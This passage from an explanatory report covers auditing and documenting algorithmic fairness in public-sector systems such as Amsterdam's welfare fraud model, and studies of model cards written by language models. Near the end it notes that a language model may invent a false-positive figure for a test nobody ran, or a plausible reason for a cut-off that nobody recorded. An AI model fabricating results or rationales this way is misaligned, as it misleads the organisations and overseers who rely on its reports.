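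Staff time is a more serious objection for small organisations. The cards in Liang and colleagues' trial took about 40 minutes each to write, but the writer had a background in AI research and did not have to test the models. Testing can take much longer. If a benefits office asked staff to recheck 400 past applications at 20 minutes each, the work would take about 133 hours, or between three and four weeks for one person.

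If an organisation wants to use AI to investigate people for fraud but can't afford to find out how often the model is wrong, it should keep its existing process. Small organisations can reduce the cost by sharing test results with other buyers of the same product, as long as their contracts allow it. They would still need to check a sample of their own cases.

### Testing from the outside

Some of the best evidence of bias has come from people who had no internal records. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries through the three commercial programs described earlier, and compared the guesses with their own labels. They did not need the companies' code, training data or permission. A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned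 women since that public test.

The method worked because anyone could submit a photograph and the researchers knew the right answers. Outsiders usually can't test a welfare model this way. In Amsterdam, journalists had several versions of the model, so they could invent an applicant and see how the score changed. They still couldn't measure how often the model was wrong, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing the outcomes of real investigations.

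The city and the journalists found a way around this. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows. The tests showed that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city had not checked for this. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

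Tests like these measure what a system does. They are less useful for explaining its behaviour or finding out who knew about a problem.

| Question | What outputs can show without records | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system make more mistakes about one group? | A reliable answer, if testers can submit cases and know the correct results and each person's group | Group membership and verified outcomes |
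| Why does it make those mistakes? | Clues, such as which details change the score | The target, training data and reasons for design choices |
| Did the same fault affect a decision two years ago? | Nothing, unless the old version still runs | Version history and logs |
| Did staff correct the mistakes? | Nothing, if the tester sees only the model's output | The model's flags alongside the staff's final decisions |
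| Did managers know about the disparity? | Nothing | Dated test reports and minutes of decisions |

External tests can expose false or incomplete documentation, and good documentation can make those tests cheaper and more informative. An organisation that controls access to both has little reason to treat one as a substitute for the other.

### Cards written by language models

Language models could reduce the cost of documentation and already do parts of it well. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested two tools on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. One reorganised existing cards under standard headings. It lost 4.5% of the separate pieces of information in the median card and put material in the wrong place in 1.9% of sections across all the cards. Its instructions were to write "Not available" under any heading for which the original card had no information. This helps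 buyers see at once when a developer has reported no results by group.

The other tool wrote new cards from research papers and technical files. A little over half had no errors. The new cards closely resembled the originals overall, but less so in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Those sections matter most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use. The quality of the new cards depended heavily on whether the model had a research paper.

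The sample probably makes the tools look more effective than they are. The researchers started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words of description. The average card is far shorter, and a tool may have little to work from when a developer writes little.

In a larger test, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026, *MetaGAI*) assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each consisting of a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page, and built a reference card from each set. They then asked language models to write the card from the paper alone. The researchers found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness. A model can fill more of a card by guessing, but the card is then more likely to contain claims that the paper does not support.

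A card may also score high on completeness while containing little information about fairness. Zhang and colleagues calculate the score as the share of the reference card's completed fields that are also completed in the new card. Suppose the reference card has eight of its ten fields filled in, and the two on bias are empty because nobody tested for it. A new card with the same eight fields filled in would score 100%, even though it contains nothing about bias.

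Three small language models drafted the reference cards, and larger ones checked and combined the drafts. Two human experts gave a sample of the edited cards average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5, so the cards were a good but imperfect standard. The three drafting models agreed closely on ethical considerations, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a developer has dealt with the ethical questions.

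A writing tool can't report the results of a test that nobody ran. If the benefits office never measured the false positive rate for Group B, a language model that supplies the figure has made it up. An AI agent with access to the model the office uses and suitable data could run the test and report the results, but the office would still have to provide reliable outcomes and group labels. The agent couldn't recover the reason for a cut-off if nobody wrote it down, though it could easily produce a plausible one.

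### Practices that the evidence favours

The most useful step is to connect the records to a decision. Before testing a model, an organisation should write down which groups it will compare, which measure it will use, how large a gap it will accept and how many people the test needs. It should also state which result would stop the release. Smart Check's team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, which gave them a reason to take the tests seriously. The same conditions need to apply after release, since Smart Check did well in the tests before the pilot but badly in the pilot.

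The organisation should run the same comparison on the process the model would replace. Otherwise it may reject a model that is less biased than its staff, or adopt one that is more biased. It should also report more than one fairness measure, because a single figure can hide a large gap, as the difference between 30% and 70% in Amsterdam shows.

Someone outside the project should check the records against the code and data. Inspectors found OxRec's errors only when they did this. The checker should be able to reproduce the main results from saved copies of the model, the test data and the settings. An organisation that cannot share personal data because of privacy law can run an outsider's tests itself and return the totals, as Amsterdam did. A language model can help to organise the records and mark what is missing, as long as a person checks its work against the original results.

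Every system also needs an owner who can suspend it and must keep its records up to date. Smart Check had an official who could end the pilot, but its register entry gives only a general email address for questions. An owner responsible for that entry could replace the claim about equal treatment with the pilot's results and the city's reasons for ending it.
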